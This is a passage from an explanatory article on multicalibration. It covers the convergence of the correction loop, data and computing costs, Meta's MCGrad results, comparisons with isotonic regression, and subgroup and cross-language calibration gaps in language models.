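The loop always ends because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. If a correction of size d affects a fraction w of the population, it lowers the average squared distance from the true probabilities by w × d². In the example, if everyone's true probability equals their group's share, this average starts at 0.1² = 0.01, and each of the four corrections lowers it by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025.

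If the loop instead starts by predicting 50% for everyone, the distance is at most 0.25. If each correction changes the predictions for at least 1% of people by at least 5 percentage points, it reduces the distance by at least 0.000025, so the loop can make at most 10,000 corrections.

The same argument shows that multicalibration need not make predictions worse overall, whereas forcing groups to have equal error rates can. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A multicalibrated test would accurately reflect that higher risk, even if it led to more false positives in that group. But multicalibration treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so it cannot repair biased labels.

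### The cost in data and computing

Each check needs enough people in one subgroup and one score range. Boxer and colleagues used COMPAS data with 6,172 defendants and 755 subgroups. Every defendant belongs to 31 subgroups, so the average subgroup has about 253 members, or about 25 in each of ten score ranges. With 25 people, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, and the loop could easily change predictions that were right.

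Reusing the same data for every check adds to this danger, because each correction determines what the loop checks next. Collecting fresh data each time would be expensive, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the information the loop receives. The loop submits its current average and receives only a pass if that average is close enough to the true share. Otherwise, it receives a slightly noisy estimate of the true share. This makes it harder for the loop to fit quirks of one sample.

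With this method, the number of cases that guarantees success grows in proportion to

log(number of subgroups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population. Adding subgroups costs little if they are large. Halving the smallest permitted share multiplies the requirement by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a method with the best possible dependence on accuracy. By its measure of error, halving the error takes eight times as much data.

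The loop checks every subgroup, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a substantial increase for every collection of subgroups. The search can be faster when the subgroups have a convenient structure, such as rules that a decision tree can find.

### MCGrad

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a multicalibration program that Meta uses to correct hundreds of its models and that produces over a million predictions per second. They say earlier methods saw limited use in industry because engineers had to list the subgroups themselves and often didn't know which to choose, and because the methods were slow with many subgroups and could make a model's predictions worse.

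MCGrad users specify a list of features but don't have to define subgroups. The method trains boosted decision trees to improve the original model's predictions, using those predictions as an extra feature. A tree can therefore split the cases by age, then by sex, then by predicted probability, and learn a correction for a group such as women over 40 with predictions below 30%.

Changing the predictions can create new errors, as it did for the group "women" in the income example. MCGrad therefore trains another set of trees on the corrected predictions, and repeats this as long as the log loss on held-out data keeps falling. If the first round doesn't lower this loss, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged.

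A second safeguard prevents extreme corrections based on too few cases. Each case with prediction p counts as p × (1 − p), and the total for every final group in a tree must be at least 20. A group needs 80 cases if its predictions are all 50%, but about 2,000 if they are all 1%, because positive outcomes are then so rare that a smaller group might contain almost none by chance.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets with 11,000 to 3.2 million records, always starting from a logistic regression. They compared MCGrad with the original loop and with a method from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), which uses boosted trees but needs a list of subgroups. They also tested isotonic regression, an ordinary correction that replaces each score with a probability and never reverses the order of two scores.

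Their measure finds, for each subgroup, the range of predictions with the largest total error, and divides that error by the amount expected from chance. The highest result in any subgroup is the multicalibration error. The table shows the average reduction:

| Method | Large automatic collection of subgroups | Short list of chosen subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Discretization-free method | 11.9% | 51% |
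| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original loop | 1.4% | 36% |

On the short lists, the discretization-free method did nearly as well as MCGrad, which was best on five of the 11 data sets. MCGrad's large advantage was on subgroups that nobody had listed. MCGrad was also much faster. With 1,000 subgroups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while the discretization-free method took 1,292 and the original loop took 5,019.

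These percentages describe the strength of the evidence for an error, not its size. In an example from the paper, two models are both off by 5 points, but the error on this scale is 2 for one and 20 for the other, which has more data. A large reduction on 3.2 million records could therefore mean that a small error became smaller.

The choice of logistic regression also makes MCGrad look better. A simple logistic regression cannot learn how features interact, so adding boosted trees would probably improve it even if calibration were not the goal. MCGrad lowered the average log loss by 10.4%, but ordinary boosted trees trained from scratch might have achieved much of that reduction, and the benchmark did not include them.

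The tests on Meta's own models are more convincing on this point. On one platform, engineers compared MCGrad with Platt scaling in live experiments on 27 models, all already boosted trees. MCGrad did significantly better on 24, and those versions went into use. On a second platform with 120 models, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of them and ECE for 86%, and the median drop in ECE was 54%.

MCGrad did not help every model. In a later test of 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad results from the platform and traced most of them to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. The production results show that MCGrad is useful to Meta, but they cover only overall performance and calibration, so they don't show how much it improved confidence within subgroups.

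### When ordinary training is enough

Training a model to minimise log loss already pushes it towards calibration in subgroups. If its predictions for older women are too low, raising them reduces the loss, and a flexible model can learn to do that. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea into a theory, but its proofs assume an idealised form of training.

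Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how often it happens in practice. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image data sets, each with 10 to 20 subgroups. Their main measure was a smoothed version of ECE in the worst subgroup. These are some of the results, in percentage points, for a model that predicts people's use of medical care:

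| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original loop | Later algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15.5 |

No correction significantly helped the neural network or the logistic regression. The other two models are older types whose scores are often poor estimates of probability, so they had much more room to improve.

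The original loop has the same result and the same accuracy, 83.5%, in every row. The best setting had probably reserved all the training data for the correction, leaving none for the model. Only about 17% of people in these data have a positive label, so always answering "no" would be about 83% accurate. The corrected models had apparently learned very little, while the neural network without a correction reached 86.4%.

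Multicalibration was more useful for images and text, where it reduced the worst subgroup's error in five of six tests. It reduced the error from 7 points to 2 for a model that examines tissue images. For a model that detects toxic comments, it reduced the error from 6 points to 4.3, but isotonic regression reduced it to 3.2 with far less computing.

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often good enough, but the two papers partly measure different things. Hansen and colleagues report the size of the error in a few subgroups, while the Meta benchmark reports the evidence for an error, and its largest gains are in a much bigger collection of subgroups. A developer can settle the question for a particular model by measuring its worst-subgroup error on held-out data, trying isotonic regression, and using a multicalibration algorithm only if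 a large error remains.

### Newer methods

The original loop puts predictions into score ranges at every step, which makes the predictions coarser. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to useful corrections. That paper and the discretization-free method both offer alternatives.

*Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) finds subgroups by clustering cases with similar internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. It fits a confidence correction for each cluster, but pulls it towards the overall correction so that small clusters don't get extreme ones. A case between two clusters gets a mixture of both corrections. The method matched or improved on strong ordinary corrections, most consistently on tabular data. It has no guarantee for any particular subgroup, such as older women.

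All these corrections normally need true labels, but Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that weaker information can be enough. Suppose a hospital has a list of confirmed patients and a random sample of people whose condition it doesn't know, and that 20% of the population is ill. If 10% of the confirmed patients are older women with predictions of about 30%, then ill women in this group make up 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the population. If 5% of the random sample belongs to the same group, 2/5 = 40% of the group is ill, so the predictions are 10 points too low. This calculation is right only if the 20% figure is correct and the confirmed patients are typical of everyone who is ill.

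Very small subgroups remain a problem for any method. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) divided the Adult data into groups of people with identical values for every feature. 37% of the non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. A correction based on groups this small would mostly fit noise, but merging them with larger groups can hide real differences.

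O'Neill and Costello estimate the rate in a group with K positives among N people as (K + 1)/(N + 2). With no positives among three people, the estimate is 20%, and with none among 100, it is about 1%. Their classifier gives no label if the data rule out both labels for a group, for example when 50 of 100 identical people are positive. That makes sense for a program whose output is a label, but a model that reports probabilities can report 50%.

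### Tools for seeing confidence by subgroup

Calibrate, the tool by Xenopoulos and colleagues, can show a user where the confidence was wrong, which a correction doesn't do. It runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and opens with one line of code. To see the reliability diagram for older women, a user selects "female" in one histogram and the higher ages in another.

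A histogram of the predictions, below the diagram, shows how many cases each part of the curve is based on. The user can select a part of the diagram, such as predictions between 70% and 80%, to see the individual cases and the counts of right and wrong answers.

Calibrate shows the subgroups the user selects and does not search for the worst-calibrated one. A search like the one used to compute MCGrad's multicalibration error could list possibly miscalibrated subgroups for the user to examine in Calibrate, preferably with data not used in the search.

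A user can check subgroups with scikit-learn by filtering the data and drawing a reliability diagram for each one. For corrections, Hansen and colleagues released a Python package with two multicalibration algorithms, Meta published the code for MCGrad, and the R package mcboost implements the original approach. These are programming packages for people who already know what they want to check, not dashboards for exploring a model.

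### What counts as a feature in text

A question typed into a chatbot has no column for age or education, so an auditor has to create the features. These can be properties of the text, such as its language, topic or length, or whether it contains certain words. Hansen and colleagues grouped online comments by whether they mentioned words such as "Muslim" or "Black", and product reviews by words such as "book" or "food". Lavi and colleagues' clusters provide similar groups without anyone choosing the words.

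Language can make a large difference. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested models in English and 16 African languages, using 500 professionally translated multiple-choice questions per language. The main results are for seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Grimbly measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, and also asked each model to state its confidence in words.

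The main measure was AUC, which here is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. In the African languages, but not in English, confidence stated in words was less well calibrated than the answer probabilities.

The models were also less accurate in the African languages, which could explain the gap. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, to match the accuracy in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared, because confidence was a poor guide to correctness on those English questions too. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained. But accuracy was still lower in the African languages at nearly every difficulty level, so this test can't show whether the gap arises because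 confidence is a worse guide in those languages or because the questions are harder.

Suppose a service passes the questions a model is least certain about to a person, to keep the model's error rate in African languages no higher than in English. On average, the models could answer only 7.6% of the questions. That figure is optimistic, because Grimbly chose the cut-offs and measured the errors on the same answers.

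Recalibrating each language with Platt scaling lowered the ECE but left the 7.6% unchanged. The correction changed the confidence values but not their order within a language, so the same answers were still the most confident. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) likewise found that corrections have to use more information about each case to improve this order. Correcting by topic within each language could improve it if the model were overconfident about some topics and underconfident about others.

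Comparisons between languages also change the wording of every question. *Calibrated?* (2026) makes a smaller change, adding only details about a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions, much as an ICE curve changes one feature and holds the rest fixed. Accuracy fell for most models, and calibration worsened even when accuracy changed little. Combining several details usually did more damage. GPT-5.1 was the most robust model tested, but some mentions of sexual orientation made its calibration significantly worse, while describing the patient as Catholic improved it. A hospital that used one confidence cut-off for all patients could therefore send the same medical question to a doctor for one patient but not for another.
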